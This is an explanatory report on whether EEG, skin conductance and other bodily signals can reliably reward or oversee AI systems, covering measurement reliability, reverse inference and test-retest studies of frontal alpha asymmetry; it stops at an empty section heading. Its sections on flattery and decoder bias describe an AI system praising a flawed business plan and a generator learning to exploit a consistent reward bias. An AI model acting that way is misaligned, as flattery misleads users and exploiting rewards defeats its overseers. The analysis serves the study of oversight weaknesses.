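# Can physiological markers of approval be trusted to oversee or reward AI systems?

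## What the signals are and how an AI system could use them

Physiological markers are bodily measurements, such as brain activity, heart rate, sweating, facial muscle activity or gaze, that researchers treat as signs of a mental state. Some researchers propose using these markers to determine whether a person approves of what an AI system is doing, and then using that information to train the system or catch its mistakes. Much of this work uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

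Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, built a system of this kind for image generators. A person wearing an EEG cap with 64 electrodes reads a text prompt and looks at the picture generated from it. A decoder, a statistical model that turns a physiological recording into a label, uses the EEG to estimate the probability that the person is satisfied. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the picture. Otherwise, a second model rewrites the prompt and the generator makes a new picture, until one passes or the system reaches its limit of attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder on EEG recordings from ten volunteers, who each looked at 130 pictures and labeled them by pressing a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied".

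### From scalp voltage to an asymmetry score

An EEG electrode picks up the summed activity of large numbers of nerve cells. EEG tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them only roughly in the brain, as Poole and Lee explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review of brain signals as feedback for learning systems. The voltage is a mixture of rhythms of different speeds. The alpha band, between 8 and 13 cycles per second (Hz), is stronger when people close their eyes.

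Zhang and colleagues let their decoder find its own patterns in the EEG. An older approach starts from one fixed quantity, frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares the alpha rhythm at matching electrodes on the left and right of the front of the head. Allen, Coan and Nazarian (2004), in *Issues and assumptions on the road from raw signals to metrics*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers cut the recording into overlapping pieces of one or two seconds, calculate how much power each piece contains at each frequency, average the results and take the power that falls in the alpha band. They then subtract the natural logarithm of the left value from that of the right:

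asymmetry = ln(right alpha power) − ln(left alpha power) = ln(right ÷ left)

If the right electrode shows an alpha power of 6 square microvolts and the left one shows 5, the score is ln(6) − ln(5), or about 0.18. Swapping the two values gives −0.18, and equal values give zero. Another person, perhaps with a thinner skull, might produce values of 12 and 10 and would still score 0.18, because the score depends only on the ratio. Scores in this field mostly lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so right-side alpha power is mostly between about 0.6 and 1.65 times the left-side power.

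The ratio also doesn't show which side of the brain changed. If both sides start at 5, a score of 0.18 can come from a rise to 6 on the right or a fall to about 4.2 on the left. Allen and colleagues point out that the difference score alone cannot separate these cases, so anyone who needs to tell them apart has to look at the two values individually.

Researchers read a higher score as relatively greater activity in the *left* frontal region because they assume that more alpha means less activity in the brain tissue below. Reasonable evidence supports this assumption. When a person sees something, alpha over the visual areas at the back of the head drops about 0.3 seconds later. Allen and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which higher alpha power at an electrode went with lower blood flow in the tissue beneath it. The evidence is less consistent during tasks. *Microstates-based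 resting frontal alpha asymmetry approach for understanding affect and approach/withdrawal behavior* lists several imaging studies in which alpha power rose together with brain activity while people performed tasks. This exception could matter here because judging an AI system's output is a task.

### Error responses and signals from the rest of the body

An error-related potential is a brief EEG response to an event that a person perceives as an error. In the early 1990s, researchers found that when people pressed the wrong key in a fast reaction task, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dipped within about 0.2 seconds, and a positive swing usually followed. Later work found a similar dip about 0.25 seconds after people saw someone else make a mistake. People also show such responses to errors by machines they do not control, which makes the signal interesting for AI.

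The shape of the response varies a good deal. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review of this work, reports peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds for people watching a cursor, but at 300 and 400 milliseconds for people watching a robot. The review could not establish one standard waveform for each type of error. Published waveforms are also averages over many events, but an AI system that reacts to a single mistake needs single-trial decoding, which uses one response without averaging.

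Signals outside the brain are simpler to measure. Sensors on the chest or wrist measure heart rate, and electrodes on the fingers measure how well the skin conducts a small current, which increases with sweating. Fear and delight can both make the palms sweat. According to *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* (2022), skin conductance consistently follows arousal (how alert or worked up a person is), and most bodily signals track arousal better than they track valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the person's state is).

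Cameras can record facial expressions, and electrodes on the cheek and brow can detect muscle movements too small to see. Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long. *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation* (Limmeechokchai, Chaisuwan and colleagues, 2026) mentions decoders that combine EEG and gaze to sort shopping decisions into "buy" and "no-buy".

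### Four things that "approval" can mean

Researchers describe what they decode as satisfaction, agreement, preference or acceptance. At least four different things hide behind these words.

Frontal asymmetry may reflect either pleasant feeling or approach motivation, which is the urge to move towards something. The two usually occur together, and early researchers took the asymmetry as a sign of pleasant feeling. But angry people feel bad and often want to advance on whatever has angered them, and *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* reports that anger, like happiness, goes with greater left frontal activity. If that is right, a high asymmetry score from someone watching a robot could mean that the person likes what the robot is doing or badly wants to take the controls.

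A match with expectation is also different from approval. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) defines "agreement" as whether an action fits what the person expects in the context. In the paper's spoken test, a conversational AI completes sentences with more or less fitting words, and one low-agreement example is "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." A listener may well find the last word surprising without thinking that the speaker has done anything wrong. Conversely, a person who has watched a system fail in the same way twenty times probably expects the next failure, but can still disapprove of it.

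Considered judgement is the verdict a person would stand by after thinking the matter over with the relevant facts. It is usually the kind of approval that matters most for overseeing an AI system, and it is also the furthest from a quick bodily reaction. A reader's body cannot react to a subtle bug in a program, or to a report's citation of a source that does not exist, until the reader notices the error.

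Flattery can produce the first three kinds of approval without the fourth. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to assess her business plan, and the system praises it warmly, as it has praised everything else she has shown it. She feels pleased, wants to keep talking, and gets the praise she expected. But the plan has an arithmetic error that will ruin the business, and if she knew about it she would reject the assessment as useless. A system that pointed out the error would surprise her unpleasantly and perhaps make her want to close the window, but a day later she would be grateful. A decoder for any of the first three kinds of approval would wrongly rank the flattering system higher.

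Which kind a decoder detects depends heavily on its training labels. Zhang and colleagues used a button press that volunteers made after viewing a picture for three seconds. They had each volunteer rate the picture again immediately and dropped trials where the two ratings disagreed, which removes hesitant answers but does not give anyone time to reflect. Mihić Zidar and colleagues trained their agreement decoder while volunteers silently judged a cursor's jumps around a grid. They labeled each jump by its direction, not by the volunteers' judgments. A jump counted as correct if it was less than 45 degrees off the straight line to the target, and as incorrect if it was more than 90 degrees off.

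Even an explicit rating can fail to reflect a person's opinion. Limmeechokchai and colleagues asked shoppers to rate a product, showed them the price, and then told them to give a different rating unless they were already at the end of the scale. The researchers note that, because of this instruction, the size of the change is not evidence that the price altered anyone's opinion. A decoder could predict such ratings perfectly and still be a poor measure of approval.

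### Training on the signal and checking with it

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions bring in more reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a good formula for the reward, so developers learn one from people's judgements. Poole and Lee describe the best-known method, by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and the difference between the scores determines how likely the person is to prefer clip A:

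probability of preferring A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and the other option scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The system then learns from the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. Poole and Lee count ChatGPT among the systems that learned from human input in broadly this way.

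A decoded bodily response can replace the person's choice or add to an existing reward. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2017) describes an early version, in which a robot's total reward is the reward for its task plus a term for its human teammate's emotional response. The second term covers only soft goals or preferences. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, decode error-related potentials to estimate the probability that the observer has perceived an error. The reward is one minus that probability, so an estimate of 0.3 yields a reward of 0.7. They combine this with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

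People don't have to wear an EEG cap while the AI system trains if a model can predict their brain responses. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), a model learns to predict the EEG response from images of driving scenes, and its prediction becomes part of the reward for a simulated driver. The driver then learns partly from an estimate of a brain response, which is itself only a sign of what someone thought.

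Every scheme based on error responses needs a rule for what to do when the decoder finds none. Commonly, the system treats its action as correct and receives a positive reward, which Poole and Lee compare to the presumption of innocence. The alternative is to treat the absence of a response as no feedback. An observer who has stopped paying attention will probably produce few error responses, and under the common rule the system would treat that as steady approval.

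In all of these cases the decoded response is a reward signal, a number that training tries to increase. A person or another part of the system uses an oversight signal to check behaviour and decide whether to intervene, without necessarily training on it. The same brain response can serve either purpose. Poole and Lee describe one experiment in which an error response made an agent less likely to repeat an action, and another in which it made a robot correct the choice it had just made. Zhang and colleagues' image system resembles the second experiment, because the generator's parameters never change.

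A decoder's mistakes have different consequences depending on whether it is used as a check or as a reward. Suppose a decoder tends to approve attractive pictures even when they show the wrong number of objects. If it is used as a check, some bad pictures get through, and the user is about as badly off as with no check. If it is used as a reward, it trains the generator to make more of these pictures. Random mistakes do less harm because learning can average over some noise, but the system can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

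The boundary between oversight and reward is not perfectly sharp. A system that keeps generating pictures until one passes selects for whatever the decoder reads as approval, including what it misreads, although the number of attempts limits this effect. A developer who stores the results of an oversight check can also train on them later.

### Why people want implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is feedback that a person gives deliberately, such as a rating or a choice. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from reactions that the person did not intend as feedback. Most of the interest in implicit feedback comes from the drawbacks of explicit feedback.

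Explicit feedback is sparse. Mihić Zidar and colleagues describe it as low in bandwidth and retrospective, since a rating at the end of a conversation does not show which sentence went wrong, whereas a decoder could in principle produce a value for every word. Frequent ratings are also tiring and interrupt whatever the person is doing. Poole and Lee note that Christiano and colleagues' method needed about 5,500 comparisons for some Atari games, which are simple by current standards. Kim and colleagues trained each version of their simulated robot arm for 150,000 time steps, and a person who pressed a button once a second would need about 42 hours to rate them all. With an EEG cap, that person would not have to press a button but would still have to watch. Kim and colleagues avoided this by replaying recordings from 12 people who had observed a robot in an earlier experiment.

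The argument from speed looks weaker. The brain's response to an observed error peaks after roughly 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, and people typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to give feedback by hand. Poole and Lee consider it unsettled whether brain signals deliver feedback faster. Saving effort with brain signals also requires work at the start. The volunteers who calibrated the agreement decoder of Mihić Zidar and colleagues watched 534 cursor jumps, after an experimenter had fitted 64 electrodes with gel.

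Politeness can also bias people's answers. *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* cites an experiment in which respondents were about 2.5 times more likely to favour a technology when they believed the interviewer had developed it, even though the alternative was identical. A bodily signal might avoid this bias, but it would not necessarily be closer to considered judgement, since a person who isn't being polite can still be mistaken.

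The case seems strongest for people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles and can leave thinking intact. For them, the realistic alternative to an imperfect signal may be very little feedback. Zhang and colleagues have these users in mind, but their ten volunteers were healthy. The decoder also learned from stretches of EEG that the researchers located by counting back from the button press, a movement that some of the intended users could not make.

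## What measurement theory requires of a feedback signal

A reading from the brain or body can guide an AI system only if it differs between outputs a person approves of and outputs the same person doesn't. Psychologists have more than a century of theory for judging whether a measurement can make such distinctions, but they have mostly wanted to tell one person from another. Much of the evidence on physiological markers also concerns differences between people, while feedback depends on differences in one person's responses to different outputs.

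### Person average, momentary state and error

Latent state-trait theory, which *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* summarises, treats each reading as the sum of three parts:

score = person's average + momentary state + error

Suppose a woman's frontal alpha asymmetry averages 0.10. She sees a picture she likes, which raises her true asymmetry to 0.13, but noise in the recording lowers the reading to 0.08. A system that rewards high scores would treat this as a drop below her average, although her true asymmetry rose.

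The usual reliability coefficient in this field is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which gives the share of variation that comes from stable differences between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it for people measured in two sessions as

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions means shifts that affect everyone, such as improvement with practice. Anything that raises one person's score and lowers another's, including a real change of mood, counts as error variance. The ICC therefore treats as error the part of the score that is needed for a reward.

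Two invented signals show how far this can go, assuming no shift that affects everyone:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between people's averages | 9 | 1 |
| Variance from momentary states | 0.5 | 8 |
| Error variance | 0.5 | 1 |
| ICC | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Real share of the variation within one person | 50% | 89% |

Signal A is better for studying temperament, and signal B is better for building a reward. Body height is an extreme example of a signal with a high ICC (close to 1) that does not change when a chatbot makes a mistake. A low ICC does not show that a signal is useful either, since pure noise also has a low ICC.

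Hedge and colleagues found the same mismatch in real data. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word and slow down when the word spells a different colour. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt. But when Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, on seven well-established tasks including this one, the reliabilities averaged only about 0.45. They attribute the low reliabilities to people differing too little from one another for the tasks to rank them consistently.

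*Electroencephalography Correlates of Well-Being Using a Low-Cost Wearable System* cites an estimate that lasting traits account for 60% of the variance in frontal asymmetry in a resting session, and momentary states for 40%. Frontal asymmetry could therefore carry a momentary signal, but the estimate doesn't show that it tracks reactions to an AI system's output, because people in a resting session aren't reacting to any. Their momentary states may instead reflect tiredness or a bad morning.

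A better-suited coefficient is available. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, recommend generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources (person, trial, day and so on) and makes researchers state what they want the scores to distinguish. In psychophysiology the answer is typically people. For feedback it would be outputs, as one person reacts to them:

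reliability for feedback = variance of true reactions to different outputs ÷ (that variance + error variance ÷ readings per output)

Averaging more readings makes a signal more reliable. Rocha and colleagues describe a study of the brain's response to a person's own mistakes in three tasks. A single response was about equally reliable in all three, but the averaged score had a reliability of 0.86 in the task where people made the most mistakes, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 in the others, because there were more responses to average.

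The same caution applies to frontal asymmetry. Towers and Allen, in *A Better Estimate of the Internal Consistency Reliability Of Frontal EEG Asymmetry*, report a reliability of about 0.90 from 100 overlapping two-second pieces of recording, which take about a minute to collect. The standard formula for how averaging affects reliability implies a value of about 0.08 for a single piece. Some of the remaining 92% of the variance may be real change from second to second, but this coefficient cannot separate that change from noise. A system that reacts to each output as it appears may have only a few such pieces to use.

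### Subtracting a personal baseline

An obvious reply is that the system can record each person's usual level and subtract it. The person's average then cancels:

score − baseline = momentary state + error − error in the baseline

As algebra this is right, and a system that skipped the step would be worse. How much it helps depends on what remains.

Coan, Allen and McKnight (2002), in *The Generalizability of Trait and State-Manipulated Frontal EEG Asymmetry*, measured 36 people in three emotional states. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 8% of the variance in asymmetry, and effects of emotion that everyone shared accounted for about 10%. Differences in how individuals responded to the same emotion accounted for another 11%, and a further 20% came from individual patterns that also depended on where the electrodes were on the frontal scalp. A baseline removes the lasting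 differences between people but not the differences in how they respond.

In the same data, the effect of emotional state had a reliability of 0.92 when averaged over all 36 people, and Coan and colleagues conclude that a single recording occasion is enough to measure it. Averaging raises the reliability because differences between individuals mostly cancel. Repeating the calculation for one person, with the same variance figures, gives about 0.33, which is much less promising for feedback. A decoder could do better by learning each person's own pattern, provided the pattern holds from one day to the next.

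A resting baseline may also miss part of the trait. According to the capability model, traits affect frontal asymmetry when a situation activates them. Rodrigues, Allen and colleagues tested this model in *Methods matter* with 56 people, using a virtual maze, an imagery task and films. A nervous person's asymmetry might be like anyone else's at rest and differ only when a robot arm swings close. Subtracting the resting level would leave this nervousness in the score, and the system could treat it as a judgment of the robot.

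Baselines also change over time. Rocha and colleagues note that skin conductance drifts with room temperature and as people get used to a situation, so a baseline recorded at nine o'clock may be wrong an hour later. Even subtracting the baseline perfectly would leave reactions to unrelated things, such as a buzzing phone or a sore back. Showing outputs in random order spreads these disturbances evenly over good and bad outputs. This is easy in a laboratory but hard in a normal conversation.

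### The noise that subtraction adds

Subtraction has a further cost, and frontal asymmetry pays it even before anyone subtracts a baseline, because it is already a difference between two readings. If two scores have equal variances and independent errors, then

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is the one between the two scores. Suppose alpha power has a reliability of 0.93 at each electrode, and left and right power correlate at 0.85, a figure chosen for illustration. The difference then has a reliability of 0.08 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.53.

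Suppose each side's signal has 100 units of variance, of which 93 are real and 7 are error. The two sides share 85 of the real units, which cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. Each side keeps 8 real units and all 7 units of its error, so 16 of the remaining 30 units are real. Metzen, Genç and colleagues (2021), in *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry*, found a roughly similar gap between the reliability of alpha power and that of alpha asymmetry.

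Subtracting a baseline lowers reliability further. If asymmetry during a task and asymmetry at rest each have a reliability of 0.53 and correlate at 0.40, the change from rest has a reliability of about 0.22. A long baseline recording reduces this loss, because averaging removes much of the baseline's error.

The formula can underestimate the reliability of a difference score. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives a version of it for before-and-after scores, but accepts that difference scores can be reliable when both parts are reliable and true change is large compared with error. Allen and colleagues defend asymmetry scores on similar grounds, citing reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.93 within a recording. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between left and right power at the standard frontal electrodes in 34 resting people. With 0.99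 as the correlation and 0.93 as the reliability, the formula gives −6, which is impossible for a reliability. Either alpha power is much more reliable than 0.93 within one recording, or the electrodes share much of their error, which subtraction removes along with the real activity they share. Both seem likely, since the electrodes record at the same moment. The 0.53 illustrates how subtraction can lower reliability and shouldn't be treated as a measured value.

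High agreement within a recording can also mislead. Rocha and colleagues warn that a persistent error can be mistaken for a stable trait. If the left electrode makes poor contact throughout a session, every minute of the recording may show the same false asymmetry, and agreement between minutes will be high.

For feedback, the reliabilities and the correlation in the formula should be calculated across different moments within one person, so studies that compare people can't supply them. Allen and colleagues mention a limiting case in which the right side exceeds the left by exactly the same amount in everyone. The difference is then unmistakable, but it has zero reliability for ranking people. Similarly, a signal that rose by exactly 0.03 in every person whenever they approved of something would be useless for comparing people but excellent as feedback.

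### How noise weakens correlations

Suppose researchers correlate a signal with people's ratings of an AI system. Error in either measurement makes the correlation smaller, by a formula that Hedge and colleagues take from the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of signal × reliability of ratings)

If the true correlation is 0.50, the signal's reliability is 0.53 and the ratings' reliability is 0.70, the researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.30. The signal would then account for 9% of the variation in ratings, compared with 25% if both were measured without error. Even if the signal followed approval perfectly, the researchers should not expect to observe a correlation above 0.61.

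Measurement error weakens correlations, so a weak observed correlation may hide a stronger relationship. Researchers who know the reliabilities of both measures can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. This correction is reasonable for studying how the brain works, but it doesn't help an AI system, which has to learn from the noisy readings themselves.

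Studies with noisy measurements also need more participants. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting a true correlation of 0.50 requires 29 participants if both measurements are perfectly reliable and 84 if both have a reliability of 0.6. Small studies with noisy measurements occasionally find a high correlation by chance, and if journals prefer striking results, the average published correlation can end up higher than the true one.

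### From the signal back to approval

None of this establishes that a signal means approval. Rocha and colleagues point out that a measure can have excellent reliability and still not reflect the process researchers assume it does.

Experiments usually put people into a certain mental state and record how their bodies respond. A feedback system has to infer the mental state from the bodily response. A signal produced by approval may not imply approval, because other states may produce it too. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this step reverse inference and holds that it is not logically valid but can provide some information. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary had discussed the same problem for bodily signals in general in 1990.

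Bayes' rule gives the amount. Reading the vertical bar as "given":

P(approval | signal) = P(signal | approval) × P(approval) ÷ P(signal)

How well a brain response indicates approval depends on how much more often it occurs with approval than without it. Suppose a person approves of half of what a system does, and the response follows 80% of the things the person approves of. If it also follows 40% of everything else, perhaps because anger or surprise sets it off, then the probability of approval after a response is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20), or about 67%. If it follows only 8% of everything else, the probability rises to about 91%. If it follows 80% of everything else, the probability stays at 50% and the response is worthless. An experiment that reports only how often the response follows approval therefore can't show whether the response is useful.

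The starting probability of approval also matters, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* stresses that it depends on the task. If the response that follows 80% of approved actions and 40% of others is used on a complaints line where callers approve of only 10% of what the system says, it raises the probability of approval from 10% to about 18%. The response is still evidence, but a system that rewarded itself at every response would usually be wrong.

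Training a decoder on examples of both approval and disapproval helps because the decoder can then learn to tell the two apart. But what it learns depends on the mix of situations in its training data. If nobody in the laboratory was angry, the decoder had no chance to learn the difference between anger and approval.

Missing signals also cause errors. Rocha and colleagues report that about 20% of healthy adults rarely or never show a measurable skin conductance response at commonly used thresholds. A system that treated the lack of a response as calm acceptance would misread these people nearly always.

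### When bad outputs are rare

The starting probability has its largest effect when a decoder serves as an alarm. Suppose 2% of an AI system's outputs are bad, and a decoder that watches for a person's disapproval is right 66% of the time on both good and bad outputs. In 10,000 outputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 132 | 68 | 200 |
| Good outputs | 3,332 | 6,468 | 9,800 |
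| Total | 3,464 | 6,536 | 10,000 |

Only 132 of the 3,464 alarms (3.8%) are true, and the decoder misses about a third of the bad outputs. For half of its alarms to be true, it would have to classify 98% of both good and bad outputs correctly.

The alarms are of some use. Someone who checked all 3,464 flagged outputs would find 132 bad ones, compared with about 69 in a random sample of the same size. Finding nearly twice as many may be worthwhile if checking takes little time. But if every alarm stops a robot or interrupts a conversation, people will probably switch the alarm off.

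A developer can set a stricter threshold, which usually makes alarms more trustworthy and misses more common. Requiring several observers to agree has a similar effect. If the system reacts only when the decoders for three observers all raise an alarm, about 13% of its alarms are true, but it catches only 29% of the bad outputs. These figures assume that the decoders make their mistakes independently. If some kinds of output mislead all three, the third observer adds little.

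### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Learning from rewards is more forgiving than raising alarms, because a learning system can combine many labels before it changes much. Suppose each label says only "approve" or "disapprove" and is right with probability *s*, whatever the output. If a person approves of a behaviour with probability *p*, the labels show approval at a rate of

(1 − *s*) + (2*s* − 1) × *p*

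The expected difference between two behaviours is therefore multiplied by 2*s* − 1, which is 0.32 when *s* = 0.66. If a person approves of behaviour A 80% of the time and behaviour B 60% of the time, the approval rates in the labels are about 60% and 53%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 6.4, but A still has the higher rate.

The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a factor of 0.32 means roughly ten times as many labels. In this example the labels also become a little more variable, and the number needed per behaviour rises from about 80 to about 940 (for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level). That many might be acceptable for feedback that people give without effort, but at *s* = 0.5 no number of labels is enough to detect the gap.

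All of this depends on the errors being unrelated to the content. Suppose the decoder also has a fault that adds 10 points to the approval rate of anything glossy, and B is glossy while A is plain. The fault raises B's score from 53% to 63%, above A's 60%, and collecting more labels will only increase the statistical confidence in this wrong ranking.

Random noise makes this kind of bias more dangerous because it shrinks the real difference between A and B but not the bonus for gloss. With perfectly accurate labels, the bonus would have to exceed 20 points to reverse the order of A and B. With labels that are right 66% of the time, anything above 6.4 points is enough. Accuracy on a mixed set of outputs won't reveal this problem, so a weak decoder with a small bias can be worse than its accuracy suggests.

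Researchers can look for such biases by varying the content while keeping the quality constant. In generalizability theory, a source of variation that a study includes at only one level is a hidden facet, which has an effect that the study cannot estimate. If all the pictures in a training set come from one image generator, the study cannot show how the decoder would respond to another generator's style. Rocha and colleagues advise including as many relevant sources of variation as possible, because leaving them out tends to make reliability look better than it is.

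### Learning from faulty ratings

Someone has to decide which of an approval decoder's training examples count as approval. Psychologists call the standard they check a test against the *criterion*. For approval decoders the criterion is often a rating, yet people want decoders partly because politeness, haste and a weakness for flattery distort ratings.

Suppose quick ratings match people's considered judgement 80% of the time, and a decoder matches the ratings 66% of the time. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the decoder matches considered judgement in 0.80 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.34 of cases, or about 60%. A published accuracy of 66% would therefore overstate how well the decoder matches considered judgement, which is what matters for oversight.

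A decoder can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If people occasionally press the wrong button at random, training on enough examples can average out these errors. But if they consistently prefer flattering answers, the decoder will learn that preference too. The usual accuracy test cannot expose this bias because it counts the decoder as wrong whenever its output differs from a rating, even if the person would later agree with the decoder.

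Researchers can avoid ratings by defining the right answer themselves, as in the experiment where they labeled a cursor's jumps by direction. This works when the task has a clear goal, but the decoder then learns the experimenters' definition, which the volunteers may not share. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* observes that people's everyday guesses about one another's minds are accurate only to the extent that the patterns they have learned are valid, and the same is true of decoders.

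A decoder therefore has to add information to the ratings it learned from. One way to test this would be to collect considered judgements for a sample of AI outputs, for instance by giving people the relevant facts and asking them again a day later. If the ratings and the decoder together predict these judgements better than the ratings alone, the signal does add information.

When a decoder replaces ratings altogether, it should be compared with the simplest alternative. For an image generator, that could be a model that predicts a viewer's verdict from the picture and the prompt alone. If this model does as well as one that also receives the viewer's EEG, there is no need to record the EEG.

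## How stable frontal asymmetry is when people are measured again

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have recorded frontal alpha asymmetry in the same people more than once, usually while the people sat and rested. These studies show whether the people who score highest on one occasion also score highest on the next. They also show how much of a reading comes from the person, the occasion and the equipment, all of which a feedback system would have to cope with. They can't show what the score means or whether a single reaction is readable.

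### Two recordings on the same day

In the largest of these studies, Metzen and colleagues analysed 370 healthy adults aged 20 to 70, who each came to the laboratory on two days. On each day the researchers recorded about two minutes of EEG with the person's eyes closed and two minutes with them open, gave about two hours of mental tests, and then made both recordings again. They used a 64-electrode system on the first day and another manufacturer's 32-electrode system on the second, so each person had eight recordings. The ICCs compare the recordings before and after the tests on the same day:

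| | Day 1, eyes closed | Day 1, eyes open | Day 2, eyes closed | Day 2, eyes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha power at F3 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Asymmetry at F3/F4 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Asymmetry at F7/F8 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Asymmetry at P7/P8 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Odd numbers mark electrodes on the left of the head and even numbers those on the right. F3 and F4 are at the front of the scalp, fairly close to the midline (frontomedial), and much research on frontal asymmetry uses this pair. F7 and F8 are further out, towards the temples (frontolateral), and P7 and P8 are near the back.

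Alpha power had ICCs between 0.87 and 0.94 at all eight electrodes examined. Asymmetry at F3/F4 reached only 0.56 to 0.68, which is not surprising for a difference between two closely related readings. Leaving aside shifts that affect everyone, two readings from the same person typically differ by √(1 − ICC) times as much as readings from two people picked at random. For alpha power that is 24% to 36% as much, and for asymmetry at F3/F4 it is 57% to 66% after a gap of only two hours.

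Average asymmetry at the front of the head was close to zero, although earlier studies had led Metzen and colleagues to expect more alpha on the left in healthy people. At F3/F4, only two of the eight recordings had averages significantly different from zero, and both leaned slightly to the right, by about 0.02. At F7/F8, one recording leaned to the left by the same amount. The expected asymmetry at the back of the head appeared in nearly every recording, so the method could detect asymmetry.

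When the average score is near zero, the sign of a person's score is unstable, even if people differ consistently around that average. If scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ICCs for F3/F4 imply that 26% to 31% of people would switch between "more active on the left" and "more active on the right" across two recordings on the same day. A system that treated positive scores as approach and negative ones as withdrawal would therefore reclassify more than a quarter of resting people within two hours.

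### Electrodes, eyes and equipment

Metzen and colleagues advise against relying on F3/F4 alone, since it was the least repeatable pair in their main analysis. In a smaller study, however, asymmetry was more repeatable near F3/F4 than near F7/F8. Mathewson, Hashemi and colleagues (2015), in *Regional electroencephalogram (EEG) alpha power and asymmetry in older adults*, recorded 38 people aged 61 to 86 before and after a demanding visual task. The ICCs near F3/F4 were 0.84 with eyes closed and 0.81 with eyes open, and those near F7/F8 were 0.76 and 0.57.

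The older adults had higher ICCs at F3/F4 because they differed much more from one another, not because their recordings were cleaner. With eyes open, their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with about 0.10 in Metzen and colleagues' second-day recordings. The part of the score that didn't repeat also varied more, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 against 0.06. Some of the spread between people may come from the method. Mathewson and colleagues averaged clusters of electrodes and recorded the voltages relative to the top of the head, whereas Metzen and colleagues used the average of all electrodes as their reference.

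Anyone watching an AI system will have their eyes open, so it matters whether asymmetry is as repeatable with eyes open as with eyes closed. Metzen and colleagues found no consistent difference at the front of the head, although asymmetry at the back was clearly more repeatable with eyes closed. The frontal electrode pair F7/F8 was more repeatable with eyes open, but only on the equipment used on the second day.

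Eye movements are a bigger worry at the front of the head, where the electrodes are close to the muscles that move the eyes. Metzen and colleagues removed eye-movement signals in their main analysis. When they reran it with those signals left in, a clear leftward asymmetry appeared at F7/F8, while the results at the back of the head hardly changed. They caution that they did not study the question systematically, and researchers in this field disagree about whether the correction is necessary. It probably is for feedback on AI systems, because a person reading a chatbot's answer moves their eyes constantly, and a difference in layout could shift the score without any difference in approval.

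The two EEG systems are hard to compare because everyone used the first system on the first day and the second on the second day, with different mental tests in between. With eyes closed, the ICC at F3/F4 was 0.68 on the first system and 0.56 on the second, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. At F7/F8 with eyes open, the second system was more reliable. The equipment may not have caused these differences, and Metzen and colleagues recommend neither system over the other.

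The formula for the asymmetry score can also affect how stable it appears. *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* (Lopez, Monachino and colleagues, 2023), a review of EEG reliability, lists results for four versions of the score from one study of 149 infants, who were recorded again two to two and a half years later. Three versions gave correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. The fourth, which first expresses alpha as a share of total power, gave 0.36. Infant brains change quickly, so the low correlations are weak evidence about adults, but the difference between formulas appeared in the same recordings.

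### From weeks to years

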